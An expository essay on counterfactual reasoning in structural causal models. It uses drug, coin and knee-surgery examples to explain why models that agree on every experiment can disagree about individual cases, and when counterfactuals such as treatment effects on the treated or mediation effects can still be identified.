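# Counterfactuals that experiments cannot settle: causal models that agree on every intervention and disagree about single cases

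## Structural causal models and the three kinds of causal question

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as "this patient would have died without the drug" or "that crash would not have happened at a lower speed." Doctors, judges and historians often make such statements, and ideas like harm, blame and regret depend on them. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists study them as part of causal inference, the theory of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data. One of its main tools is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1990s on. A researcher with a complete model could compute the probability of any counterfactual about its variables. But researchers almost never have a complete model, and two models that predict the same results for every possible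 experiment can still differ on what would have happened to a single patient.

### A drug, a symptom and three equations

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model as a set of variables the modeller wants to explain, one equation for each of them, a set of noise variables, and a probability distribution over the noise variables. A noise variable, also called an exogenous variable, is a factor that the modeller leaves unexplained but that helps to fix the value of something in the model.

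Their medical example has three variables of interest, each either 0 or 1. Z is hypertension, X is a drug, and Y is survival. There are four noise variables, all independent of one another. U_R equals 1 for the 25 per cent of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease. U_Z, U_X and U_Y stand for whatever else bears on the symptom, the prescription and survival, and they equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The equations are:

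- Z = 1 if U_R = 1 and U_Z = 1; otherwise Z = 0.
- X = 1 if Z = 1 and U_X = 1, or if Z = 0 and U_X = 0; otherwise X = 0.
- Y = 1 if the patient takes the drug and is resistant; or goes without it, is resistant and has U_Y = 1; or goes without it, is not resistant and has U_Y = 0. Otherwise Y = 0.

Put in words, only resistant patients develop hypertension, and nearly all of them do. Physicians prescribe the drug against hypertension and follow that rule nine times in ten. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, and no other patient survives it. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients live and 30 per cent of the rest. (That U_Y = 1 is good news for a resistant patient and bad news for anyone else has no medical meaning. The example needs a coin flip there, and this is how its makers wired it.)

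Each equation is a one-way assignment in which the right-hand side determines the left. An equation together with the distribution of its noise is a mechanism. The model's graph has an arrow into each variable from the variables its equation uses, which here gives Z → X → Y. Resistance enters the equations for both hypertension and survival, so the graph also has a dashed, two-headed arrow between Z and Y, the usual sign for a hidden common cause. Bareinboim and colleagues allow no loops, so once the noise variables have their values, the equations determine the other variables one after another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) stress in *Agent Incentives* that all the randomness is in the noise. The model represents a unit, here a patient, as one setting of the four noise variables.

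A model is Markovian if the noise variables in different equations are independent and none is shared. The drug model is not Markovian because U_R appears in more than one equation. If researchers measured resistance and added it as a fourth variable R, with the equation R = U_R, each noise variable would appear in only one equation. Whether a model is Markovian therefore depends partly on what researchers have been able to measure, and in medicine they have often measured too little.

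### Interventions and potential responses

An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation and the noise distribution unchanged. Giving everyone the drug, for example, is written do(X=1). Hypertension then no longer influences who takes the drug, though it still occurs in the same patients. Econometricians had this idea in the 1940s, before Pearl's work, and in 1960 Strotz and Wold spoke of "wiping out" an equation.

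The potential response Y_1 of a patient is the value Y takes for that patient under do(X=1), and Y_0 is the value under do(X=0). Both are functions of the noise alone. In the drug model only U_R and U_Y matter for them, which leaves four kinds of patient:

| Resistant (U_R) | U_Y | Share of patients | With the drug (Y_1) | Without the drug (Y_0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 17.5% | lives | lives |
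| yes | 0 | 7.5% | lives | dies |
| no | 1 | 52.5% | dies | dies |
| no | 0 | 22.5% | dies | lives |

The drug saves 7.5 per cent of all patients and kills 22.5 per cent. For the remaining 70 per cent it makes no difference.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Anyone with access to the hospital's records could find out whether treated patients recover more often. Among patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not.

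Treating everyone would lower survival. The shares in the table add up to 25 per cent survival under do(X=1) and 40 per cent under do(X=0). The records are misleading because physicians give the drug to patients with hypertension, who are all resistant. As a result, about 74 per cent of the treated are resistant, compared with only about 5 per cent of the untreated. A randomised trial removes this distortion by assigning treatment with a coin flip, regardless of hypertension. Under the physicians' own habits, 44 per cent of patients survive, more than under either uniform policy.

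Suppose a patient received the drug and lived. Would she have lived without it? The 32 per cent from the records comes from other people, most of whom lack her resistance. The 40 per cent from the trial is an average over everyone, and we already know that she is one of those who live when given the drug.

Pearl sorts causal questions into these three kinds, and calls the scheme the ladder of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues make the sorting exact by looking at which probability expressions a question requires:

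- Association, or seeing, needs only probabilities of what happens when nobody interferes, such as P(Y=1 | X=1).
- Intervention, or doing, needs probabilities of potential responses under one intervention at a time, such as P(Y_1=1), which is the same thing as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). These make up the interventional distributions, which ideal experiments reveal.
- Counterfactuals, or imagining, need probabilities that put different worlds into one expression, such as P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0), the share of patients who live with the drug and would die without it. (Potential responses can also be nested inside one another.) These make up the counterfactual distributions.

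The boundaries between the kinds of causal question depend a little on convention. One example is the average effect of the drug on the patients who actually got it. In the drug model, 74 per cent of them survive, and about 60 per cent would have survived without it, so the drug on average helps the patients physicians choose for it, although it harms the population on average. In Pearl's notation this effect can count as counterfactual, because it combines the treatment patients really had with the response they would have had under another. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, class it as interventional. Their test is whether a quantity depends on how the two potential responses go together in the same people. An average difference does not, because survival with the drug and survival without it can each be averaged over the treated group separately.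 Wu and Wang point out that the choice of label changes nothing about the data, which seems right. On either convention, the question about the woman who took the drug and lived is counterfactual.

### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps, which Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) set out in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*. Abduction uses the evidence about the case to update the distribution of the noise. Action replaces the equation for the variable to be changed. Prediction uses the altered equations and the updated noise distribution to compute the outcome.

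For the woman who took the drug and lived, abduction gives U_R = 1, because nobody without resistance survives the drug. Her survival is no evidence about U_Y, which does not affect the outcome for people who take the drug, so U_Y still equals 1 with probability 0.7. The action step replaces the prescription equation with X = 0. In the prediction step, a resistant patient without the drug lives if U_Y = 1, so she would have lived with probability 0.7. There is therefore a 30 per cent chance that the drug saved her.

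The first step takes more work in Bareinboim and colleagues' calculation. They ask whether the drug would have saved patients who went without it and died. Each such patient could be one of two types.

- A resistant patient goes without the drug 14 per cent of the time and then dies 30 per cent of the time. Resistant patients are a quarter of the population, so this sort makes up 0.25 × 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.0105 of all patients.
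- A patient without resistance goes without the drug 90 per cent of the time and then dies 70 per cent of the time, which comes to 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.4725.

Together they make 0.483, and the resistant share of that is 0.0105 / 0.483, or about 0.022, which gives the updated distribution of U_R. If we set X = 1 and rerun the equations, a patient lives exactly if she is resistant, so the drug would have saved about 2 per cent of these people. For the patients who went without the drug and lived, the same procedure gives a probability of about 11 per cent that they would have lived with it, so roughly nine in ten of them would have died if treated.

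The same equations give four different figures for "survival with the drug" (74, 25, 2 and 11 per cent), depending on how much is known about the patients and whether anyone overrides the prescription.

The actual and imagined cases have different values of X and may differ in everything X affects, but they share the same noise and the equations that the intervention leaves unchanged. We can therefore learn about the imagined outcome from the actual one only by using the actual outcome to infer the noise. Without this step, abduction, the answer for the treated survivor would be 40 per cent, the same as for a patient about whom nothing is known.

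Keeping the noise fixed is also a factual assumption that the patient's resistance, and whatever U_Y stands for, would have been the same had she not taken the drug. This is easy to accept for an inborn trait but less obvious for U_Y, a catch-all that nobody has measured and that might include things that happen after the prescription.

A causal Bayesian network has the same sort of graph as a structural causal model, but in place of equations and noise it has only a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. Such a network, with resistance included, would record that resistant patients without the drug survive 70 per cent of the time. Probabilities like this are enough to predict the result of any intervention. But the network does not record whether a particular resistant patient belongs to the 70 per cent or the 30, so there is nothing to carry over from her actual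 case to the imagined one. Pearl once wrote that his three steps work for these networks too. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) accepts the procedure for models with equations but reports a proof by Beckers that extending it to networks was a mistake.

### Why one patient never shows both responses

We cannot directly compare Y_1 and Y_0 for a single patient, because nobody can observe both responses on the same unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". If the patient takes the drug, we observe Y_1, and Y_0 is what would have happened without the drug. Holland's own example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and so cannot spend that year on the old one.

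People often feel that they have seen both outcomes for a single case, as when they flick a light switch on and off. Holland replies that this rests on assumptions, which are very plausible for light switches. One, which he calls temporal stability, is that the response to "off" doesn't depend on when one tries it. Another, causal transience, is that having tried "off" doesn't change the response to "on". The inference would look much weaker if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason beforehand. A laboratory scientist can rely instead on unit homogeneity, treating two carefully prepared samples as if they would respond identically. Holland grants that science has got very far this way, but insists that one can never be certain such assumptions hold.

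A person can test aspirin imperfectly by taking it for one headache and not for the next, hoping that the headaches are alike. Even this is impossible in the survival example, because patients who died without the drug cannot then be given it. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that no conceivable experiment could sample from the distribution the question is about.

Statisticians instead ask about a population. If a trial gives the drug to some patients at random and withholds it from others, the difference in survival rates estimates the average of Y_1 − Y_0 over everyone. In the drug model that average is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15. This is the right number for a health official choosing between treating everyone and treating no one. But it is not the effect on any patient, since each individual effect is 1, 0 or −1, and Holland warns that the average may be irrelevant when one particular unit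 is of interest, however carefully it is estimated. No matter how large the trial, it estimates the 25 per cent survival rate with the drug from one set of people and the 40 per cent rate without it from another, so it does not reveal the shares of the four kinds of patient in the table, which came from the equations.

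## Two models that agree on every experiment and disagree about one patient

In the drug model, a trial could not reveal the shares of the four kinds of patient. The same problem arises with two coin flips and no hidden common cause, so it does not depend on the hidden resistance or the unusual role of U_Y.

### Two coins

A doctor flips a fair coin, X, to decide whether a patient gets a treatment (X = 1) or does not (X = 0). Another fair coin, the noise variable U, represents everything else that affects the patient's recovery, Y. The coins are independent, so both of the following models are Markovian.

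- Model A: Y = U. The treatment makes no difference to anyone.
- Model B: Y = X XOR U, which means that Y = 1 if exactly one of X and U equals 1. Patients with U = 0 recover only if treated, and patients with U = 1 recover only if left alone.

Without intervention, both models produce each of the four combinations of X and Y a quarter of the time. In both, half the patients recover under do(X=1) and half under do(X=0). If Y is forced to a value, X still takes each of its values half the time, and if both variables are forced, both values are fixed. These are all the possible interventions on X and Y, so the models agree on every intervention.

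If a treated patient recovered, then U = 1 in model A, so she would also have recovered without the treatment. In model B, U = 0, so she would not have. Abduction, action and prediction can be carried out in both models, but they give opposite answers, each certain within its model.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use a variant of model B and remark that experiments on it reveal little interesting causal structure. This is an understatement, because in model B the treatment decides every patient's outcome. A trial finds no effect only because the treatment helps half of the patients and harms the other half. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, notes that many researchers take a missing arrow in a causal graph to mean that no randomised trial would find a difference. They would therefore leave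 out the arrow from X to Y in model B.

### A trial with recovery rates of 70 and 50 per cent

The coins cancel out exactly, which may look like a trick. Suppose instead that in an ideal randomised trial, large enough for sampling error not to matter, 70 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 50 per cent without it, so P(Y_1=1) = 0.7 and P(Y_0=1) = 0.5.

Let q be the share of patients who recover only if treated. The literature calls this share the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Once we know q, the two recovery rates fix the other three shares:

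| | Would recover untreated | Would not recover untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover if treated | 0.7 − q | q | 0.7 |
| Would not recover if treated | q − 0.2 | 0.5 − q | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The trial gives the totals in the margins but not q. If we raise q by one percentage point, the shares of patients the treatment helps and harms each rise by a point, the shares who always recover and who never recover each fall by a point, and every row and column total stays the same. The only limit is that no share can be negative, so q can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5.

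A filled-in table like this is a coupling, a joint distribution of two potential responses that keeps each response's own distribution the same. A structural causal model can also produce each permitted q. Let U be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of X. A treated patient recovers if U is below 0.7, and an untreated one recovers if U lies between q and q + 0.5. These ranges have lengths 0.7 and 0.5, so the model fits the trial for every permitted q. Patients with U below q recover only if treated.

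Three values of q are worth remembering:

| q | Always recover | Only if treated | Only if untreated | Never recover | Treated patients who recovered and would not have done so otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (monotone) | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.35 (independent) | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.50 (largest possible) | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 71% |

At q = 0.20 the mechanism is monotone, so treatment never turns a recovery into a failure, and the whole difference between the two recovery rates comes from the fifth of patients who benefit. At q = 0.35 the two potential responses are independent, so a patient's outcome with treatment gives no information about her outcome without it. At q = 0.50 the treatment helps as many patients as possible given the two recovery rates, and it also harms as many as possible, so every treated patient who failed to recover would have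 recovered without treatment.

The last column is q divided by 0.7, because 70 per cent of treated patients recover. If a lawyer asked whether the treatment "probably" made the difference for a recovered patient, the answer would be no at 29 per cent and yes at 71 per cent, and both figures are consistent with the same trial results.

The table also covers more complicated models with many noise variables. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) proves that if the observed variables have finitely many values, noise variables with finitely many values can reproduce every counterfactual distribution that any model with the same graph can produce. For one yes-or-no cause, one yes-or-no effect and no hidden common cause, the effect's noise needs only four values, one for each way of responding to the cause, and these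 are the four kinds of patient in the table. The paper uses this result to compute ranges like "0.2 to 0.5" for graphs too large to work out by hand in a small table.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Models A and B are interventionally equivalent, meaning they give the same distribution under every intervention. They are not counterfactually equivalent, because that would also require them to give the same joint distribution of outcomes across any set of interventions, with the same noise in each.

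*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) builds an enlarged "twin" of each model by adding a copy of every observed variable. The copies follow the same equations and share the original noise. Two models are counterfactually equivalent if their twins are interventionally equivalent. When we set the original X to 1 and its copy to 0, Y and its copy always have the same value in model A's twin and always differ in model B's. If we could run this experiment on a patient and a twin with identical noise, a single pair would be enough to distinguish the models.

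Models can differ even when they agree on every counterfactual. In Ibeling and Icard's variant of model B, a patient recovers if the two coins match rather than if they differ. Swapping heads and tails on U turns one version into the other, and every counterfactual stays the same. U matters only through how it relates the potential responses to one another.

The equations alone do not settle the counterfactuals either, even for models that agree on all experiments. We can write the 70/50 model with a noise variable that records which of the four kinds a patient belongs to, and an equation that looks up her outcome. Moving between permitted values of q then changes the distribution of the noise but not the equations or the experimental results.

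### The causal hierarchy theorem

Examples like these are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues show with their causal hierarchy theorem that, roughly, observational data almost always leave some question about interventions open, and complete knowledge of all interventions almost always leaves some counterfactual question open.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the exact version using the idea of a collapse. The counterfactual layer of a structural causal model collapses to the interventional one if every other model over the same variables that agrees with that model on all interventional distributions also agrees with it on all counterfactual distributions. According to the theorem, the models with a collapse form a set of measure zero.

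The measure is Lebesgue measure, the usual mathematical notion of length, area or volume. Bareinboim and colleagues group all models that are counterfactually equivalent and encode each group numerically as a point in a space. "Almost always" means that the points where a collapse occurs take up no volume in that space, just as a line on a sheet of paper takes up no area.

The four shares in the table above add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers, so the possible mixes of patients fill a solid tetrahedron with one pure kind of patient at each corner. A trial fixes two of the three numbers, so the mixes that fit it lie along a straight line through the solid. For the 70/50 trial, that line runs from q = 0.2 to q = 0.5, and for the two-coin trial it runs from model A to model B. The line shrinks to a single point only if everyone or no one recovers in one arm of the trial. Such mixes lie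 on four of the tetrahedron's six edges and take up none of its volume.

The theorem's "almost always" does not give the probability that a particular real system has a gap, because the world's mechanisms are not drawn at random from this space. Ibeling and Icard show that a fully deterministic model always collapses, since each intervention has only one possible result and the results can be paired in only one way. Light switches and many machines are close to deterministic. Even when a model does not collapse, experiments may still settle some counterfactuals, since one unsettled counterfactual is enough to prevent a collapse. The gap may also be tiny. If 99 per cent recovered with treatment and 1 per cent without it, q would have to lie between 0.98 and 0.99, which is precise enough for most purposes.

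*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) gives general bounds on how much information the answers to higher-level questions contain beyond the answers to lower-level ones.

Ibeling and Icard prove that, without assumptions, observational data never determine all the interventional distributions. But interventional data sometimes determine all the counterfactual distributions, which raises the question of whether researchers could find out that they have such a case.

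Ibeling and Icard show that they could not. They use topology, the mathematics of closeness, partly because critics object that results about measure zero depend on the choice of measure. They call a hypothesis about experimental results verifiable if some series of tests, on ever larger samples, keeps the chance of wrongly confirming it below a fixed limit and is sure to confirm it in the long run if it is true. A hypothesis is verifiable only if, whenever it holds for one set of recovery rates, it also holds for all rates close enough to them. "More than half of the treated recover" meets this condition, but "all of the treated recover" does not, because it is true at 100 per cent and false at 99.999 per cent, and no finite trial can rule out a rate of 99.999 per cent.

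Collapse is of the second sort. Its cases form what topologists call a meager set, which is a union of countably many sparse pieces. A piece is sparse if every region, however small, contains a smaller region that misses the piece entirely. Such a set has no leeway anywhere. The proof uses the same step as the table, shifting a small share of patients from "always" and "never" to "helped" and "harmed" while every experimental result stays the same. It works even if researchers know the time order in which the variables take their values.

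No experiment can verify an assumption that would let us work out every counterfactual from observational and experimental data. Researchers may still have good reasons to believe such an assumption, but those reasons must come from outside the trial, such as from knowledge of how the drug acts on the body.

### What trials fix and what they leave free

De Lara splits a Markovian model into two parts. The first is the causal Bayesian network (he calls it a causal graphical model), which fixes every interventional distribution. The second is a coupling for each variable, which gives the joint distribution of the values the variable would take under each setting of its direct causes. In the 70/50 example, the network contains the graph X → Y, the rates of 70 and 50 per cent and the share of treated patients, and the coupling is q.

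De Lara calls the pair a canonical representation. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf used that name in a 2017 textbook, and Balke and Pearl used a similar rewriting in 1994 to calculate ranges for counterfactual probabilities. De Lara proves that every Markovian model has such a representation, that every permitted choice of couplings comes from some structural causal model, and that two models are counterfactually equivalent if and only if they have the same representation. So once the network is given, only the couplings remain to be chosen, and no trial can help choose them.

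His example is a trial of a drug at doses from 0 to 10. The average health score at dose t is 10·sin(πt/14), which rises up to dose 7 and then falls, and individual scores are normally distributed around the average with standard deviation 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, well below the average of about 7.8 for that dose. What would she have scored at a dose of 6, where the average is about 9.7?

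- If her noise is simply added to the average, she stays equally far below it, and her score would have been about 6.9.
- If the noise changes sign for doses above 5, the unlucky at low doses become the lucky at high ones, and she would have scored about 12.6.
- If her noise at the two doses is only partly correlated, as in De Lara's third model, the answer is a distribution rather than a number. It has a mean of about 8.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.8.

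All three models fit the trial perfectly, but they differ on whether a higher dose would hurt anyone. In the model with added noise, raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves every patient's score by the same amount. In the model with the change of sign, it leaves about one patient in six worse off.

The change of sign at dose 5 looks contrived, and most people would prefer the added noise. I don't think De Lara would disagree, but his complaint is about researchers who make such a choice without noticing. A modeller who writes "average plus noise" assumes that patients keep their rank from one dose to another, and adjusting the average or the spread doesn't remove that assumption. He also warns against writing an effect as an increasing function of its noise "without loss of generality", as some papers do. This is harmless for predicting experiments, since some function of that form always fits,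 but for counterfactuals it amounts to choosing a coupling. The same is true of Gumbel-max models, which are popular in machine learning for outcomes with several categories.

### Would more data or a finer model help?

A trial with a million patients would estimate the 70 and the 50 more precisely, but it would not narrow the range for q, which was calculated from the exact rates and so does not come from sampling error. More kinds of experiment would not help either. Ibeling and Icard's imaginary researcher sees the results of every conceivable intervention at every stage and still cannot verify a collapse.

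De Lara makes a related point about variables such as race, which nobody knows how to assign at random. Causal claims about them are hard to test, though a clever enough procedure might make them testable. Even then, no one would see how the same person would have fared with a different race.

A more serious proposal is to use a finer model. Suppose that researchers discover a gene that half of the patients carry. Among carriers, 90 per cent recover with treatment and 20 per cent without. Among non-carriers, the figures are 50 and 80 per cent. The averages are still 70 and 50, but the treatment lowers the recovery rate among non-carriers, so it must harm some of them. If we work out the range of q for each half and average the two ranges, we get a q between 0.35 and 0.50. Knowing about the gene therefore rules out the monotone answer, which the original trial allowed.

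Learning about the steps between treatment and recovery can also narrow the range. Suppose the treatment works only by clearing an infection, which 75 per cent of treated and 50 per cent of untreated patients clear. Of those who clear it, 90 per cent recover, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The overall recovery rates are again 70 and 50 per cent. If the model is Markovian, one coupling governs how the infection responds to treatment and a separate one governs how recovery responds to the infection. No combination of the two makes q larger than 0.475, a small improvement on 0.50.

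So the objection has some merit. If researchers kept finding such variables until everyone or no one recovered in each subgroup, experiments could settle the counterfactual. In model B, for instance, they would only need to find a way to measure U. Bareinboim and colleagues grant that this may sometimes be possible in molecular biology and Newtonian physics.

But the theorem also applies to the longer list of variables, so models that agree on every experiment can still disagree about one patient until the outcome is fully determined. Medical researchers rarely get close to that point. *Neural Causal Abstractions* extends the theorem to pairs of models with different levels of detail, such as one that tracks individual cells and one that tracks only organs. Even if the two models agree on every experiment, they generally need not agree on counterfactuals.

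A last option is to assume that patients fall into a few unobserved groups, such as stages of a disease, as De Brouwer (2022) does in *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables*. He also assumes that the groups respond differently enough for a patient's outcome to reveal her group. Her outcome at another dose should then be close to what is typical for her group at that dose. He proves that, with enough data, the average error is at most about as large as the spread of outcomes within a group.

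However, the data at each dose show only that the outcomes form, for example, three clusters. They don't show which cluster at dose 6 contains the people from a given cluster at dose 4. This is the coupling problem again, for groups instead of individuals. De Brouwer solves it by assuming that doses vary continuously and that each group's outcomes change smoothly with the dose, so one can follow a cluster from 4 to 6. The assumption is plausible for many drugs, but no trial could detect patients who trade places between clusters as the dose changes. And if the treatment is all or nothing, as in the 70/50 trial, one can't follow a cluster this way because there are no intermediate doses.

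## Which counterfactuals experiments do settle

The models that made the same predictions for every experiment differed in how they paired two responses of the same variable in one patient. Many counterfactual questions don't depend on that pairing, and experiments can answer them.

### The effect of treatment on the treated

In the drug model, about 60 per cent of the patients who took the drug would have survived without it. A researcher who doesn't know the model's equations can calculate this figure from the hospital's records and a trial on the same population.

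The trial shows that 40 per cent of all patients would survive if nobody got the drug. The records show that 22.7 per cent of all patients went without the drug and lived. The other 17.3 per cent must be people whom the physicians would have treated. Physicians treat 29 per cent of patients, so about 60 per cent of treated patients (17.3 out of 29) would have survived without the drug.

Shpitser and Pearl (2007) point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that an algebraic trick like this works for any causal graph if the treatment has only two values. With three doses, the subtraction would leave two groups of patients mixed together, and whether experiments can separate them depends on the graph.

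If the model is Markovian, we don't even need the subtraction. In the graph X → Y, the treatment a patient gets depends only on the noise U_X, and her potential response Y_x depends only on U_Y. These are independent, so learning which treatment she got tells us nothing about how she would respond to another:

P(Y_x = y | X = x′) = P(Y_x = y) = P(Y = y | do(X = x))

The drug model isn't Markovian, but the same reasoning works within groups. Physicians look only at hypertension, so among patients with the same hypertension status, chance alone determines who gets the drug. Without the drug, 70 per cent of patients with hypertension survive, as do about 31 per cent of the others. Of the treated patients, 74 per cent have hypertension, so the share who would have survived without the drug is 0.74 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.31, again about 0.60.

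The argument fails once we also consider the patient's own outcome. In the 70/50 trial, a treated patient's recovery is evidence about U, and U also determines whether she would have recovered without treatment.

### Parallel worlds and conflicts

Given a causal graph and a counterfactual probability, Shpitser and Pearl's general procedure either expresses that probability in terms of experimental results or determines that no such expression exists.

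In their example, a patient has taken dose x′ of drug X and dose d of drug D, and we know that a symptom Z takes the value z under dose d. The question is how likely the outcome Y=y would be if she had taken dose x of drug X instead. Drug X affects Y through an intermediate variable W, and drug D affects Y through Z (X → W → Y and D → Z → Y). A hidden common cause also links X and Y. The question involves three worlds: the actual one, one with do(X=x) and one with do(D=d).

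1. Draw a copy of the graph for each world, and let all the copies share the same noise. Shpitser and Pearl call this the parallel worlds graph.
2. Merge copies that must be the same variable, which are those with the same equation, the same noise and direct causes with the same values. Drug X has no influence on Z, and D equals d in all three worlds, so the three copies of Z become one. (If the question gives two merged copies different values, its probability is zero.)
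3. Keep only the variables that bear on the question, and group those that hidden common causes or shared noise connect. Here X and Y_x form one group, and W_x is on its own.
4. Check whether a single experiment could produce each group.

The example passes. An experiment that sets X to x gives the distribution of W. Another sets W and Z, leaves X alone, and records X and Y together. The answer is

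Σ_w P(W=w | do(X=x)) · P(Y=y, X=x′ | do(W=w, Z=z)) / P(X=x′)

Now suppose that X also affected Y directly. The equation for Y_x would then use X = x, while the observed value of X is x′, and both values would appear in the same group. No single experiment gives X both values, and researchers can't split the group between two experiments because the hidden common cause connects its members. The procedure fails when the same variable has to take two different values within one connected group.

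The pair Y_1 and Y_0 always has this conflict, because both use the noise of Y but need different values of X, so trials cannot fix q. The conflict can also arise between two different variables. Suppose a treatment may cause headache and nausea, and a hidden fair coin affects both. In one model, a patient gets both symptoms if the coin lands heads, whatever her treatment. In the other, treated patients get both on tails and untreated patients get both on heads. In both models, half the patients in any experiment on the treatment have both symptoms and the rest have neither. But a patient's headache outcome with treatment always matches her nausea outcome without it in the first model, and never does in the second.

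Shpitser and Pearl prove that whenever the procedure fails, there are two models with the same graph that agree on every experiment and disagree about the counterfactual. But a graph doesn't show how many values a variable has. If nobody had recorded hypertension, the drug model's graph would be X → Y with a hidden common cause. The procedure would then report a conflict for the treated patients' survival without the drug, even though the subtraction above gives 60 per cent.

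### Nested counterfactuals and the mediation formula

Knee replacement improves people's quality of life partly by helping them walk faster. Andrews and Didelez (2020) use this example in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* to ask how much of the benefit comes from walking speed and how much from other things. Let X=1 mean surgery, M=1 a normal walking speed and Y=1 a good quality of life. The graph has X → M → Y and X → Y.

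Answering the question requires a nested counterfactual, a potential response in which one variable is set to the value it would have had under another intervention. Y_{0,M_1} is the quality of life a patient would have without surgery if she walked as she would have after it.

Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, prove that we can always rewrite such a quantity without nesting:

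P(Y_{0,M_1} = y) = Σ_m P(Y_{0,m} = y, M_1 = m)

We can see why if we group the patients by the walking speed they would have after surgery. For everyone with M_1 = m, the nested response is Y_{0,m}, whatever we assume about the noise. Correa and colleagues then look for conflicts much as Shpitser and Pearl do, but their algorithm also works when researchers have run only some of the possible experiments.

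For averages, two steps lead to what Pearl derived in 2001 and the literature now calls the mediation formula:

- E[Y_{0,M_1}] = Σ_m P(M_1=m) · E[Y_{0,m} | M_1=m], by sorting patients as above.
- E[Y_{0,M_1}] = Σ_m P(M_1=m) · E[Y_{0,m}], if Y_{0,m} is independent of M_1.

The independence holds in a Markovian model because M_1 depends only on the noise of M, and Y_{0,m} only on the noise of Y. Trials do not determine how two responses of the same variable are coupled, but this does not affect the formula, which uses only one response of M and one of Y.

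Suppose that 80 per cent of patients walk at normal speed after surgery and 50 per cent without it, and that experiments which also set walking speed give these shares with a good quality of life:

| | Normal speed | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| With surgery | 80% | 40% |
| Without surgery | 60% | 20% |

Overall, 72 per cent do well with surgery (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) and 40 per cent without it. By the formula, 52 per cent would do well without surgery but with the walking speeds that surgery brings, so better walking accounts for 12 of the 32 points. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 gives 60 per cent for Y_{1,M_0}, which is surgery with the walking speeds people have without it. The difference between this and the 40 per cent is the natural direct effect, here 20 points. (The two routes don't always give the same split. They do here because surgery adds 20 points at either walking speed.)

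### Independence between different worlds

The second step of the derivation relies on the cross-world independence assumption, which links Y_{0,m}, from a world without surgery, to M_1, from a world with it. No patient is ever in both worlds, and critics object that no experiment can test the assumption. Andrews and Didelez explain that a test would need a kind of crossover trial in which researchers observe a patient under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe her under the other. Researchers cannot return a patient to her earlier state after a knee replacement.

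*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) compares classes of causal model that differ on cross-world independence. Pearl's models with independent noise imply it. Robins's class, which dates from 1986, assumes independence only among responses within a single world, and this isn't enough for the formula. A researcher can draw the same graph for either class.

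Andrews and Didelez adapt an example from Robins and Richardson to show how the assumption could fail. In the example, a gene damages the knee joint from about the age of 50 and also makes surgical scars worse. Without surgery, carriers walk more slowly. With surgery they walk normally, because the gene can't affect an artificial joint, but their scars lower their quality of life. The gene therefore affects both M_0 and Y_{1,m}, which makes them dependent. But it never affects both walking speed and quality of life in the same world, so a researcher who looked for an ordinary common cause of the two would not find one.

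Without the assumption, experiments give only a range. For yes-or-no variables, Andrews and Didelez report bounds that go back to Robins and Richardson. With my invented figures, the natural direct effect could be anything from −10 to +50 points, so the experiments couldn't establish whether surgery helps or harms people apart from its effect on walking.

The error from wrongly assuming independence may be much smaller than that range. Andrews and Didelez calculated it for 327,680 parameter combinations they considered plausible for the surgery example. With a yes-or-no outcome, the formula was off by at most about 4 percentage points. That can still matter. In one such case, the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7, while the bounds ran from about −42 to +57 points.

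Defenders can say that such a gene is an odd thing to worry about, because it has to affect walking only without surgery and quality of life only with it. Andrews and Didelez admit that no study has found a gene with exactly these properties. They accept that the assumption is untestable but still think that studying causal pathways can be useful for public health, as long as researchers argue for the assumption case by case. Shpitser and Pearl argue more generally that researchers have to analyse counterfactuals to find out which ones are testable and what assumptions would make the others testable. They were replying to the statistician Philip Dawid, who had argued against using counterfactuals at all because nobody can test them directly.

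I think this is a good reason to keep asking the questions, but it doesn't remove the critics' worry that if the independence assumption is wrong, no amount of data will reveal it.

Some researchers instead ask what would happen if each patient without surgery were given a walking speed drawn at random from the distribution of speeds after surgery. The mediation formula is then correct without any cross-world assumption, because the draw does not depend on the patient. But Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, object that the result need not describe how the treatment works, and that doctors will rarely assign anything at random in this way.

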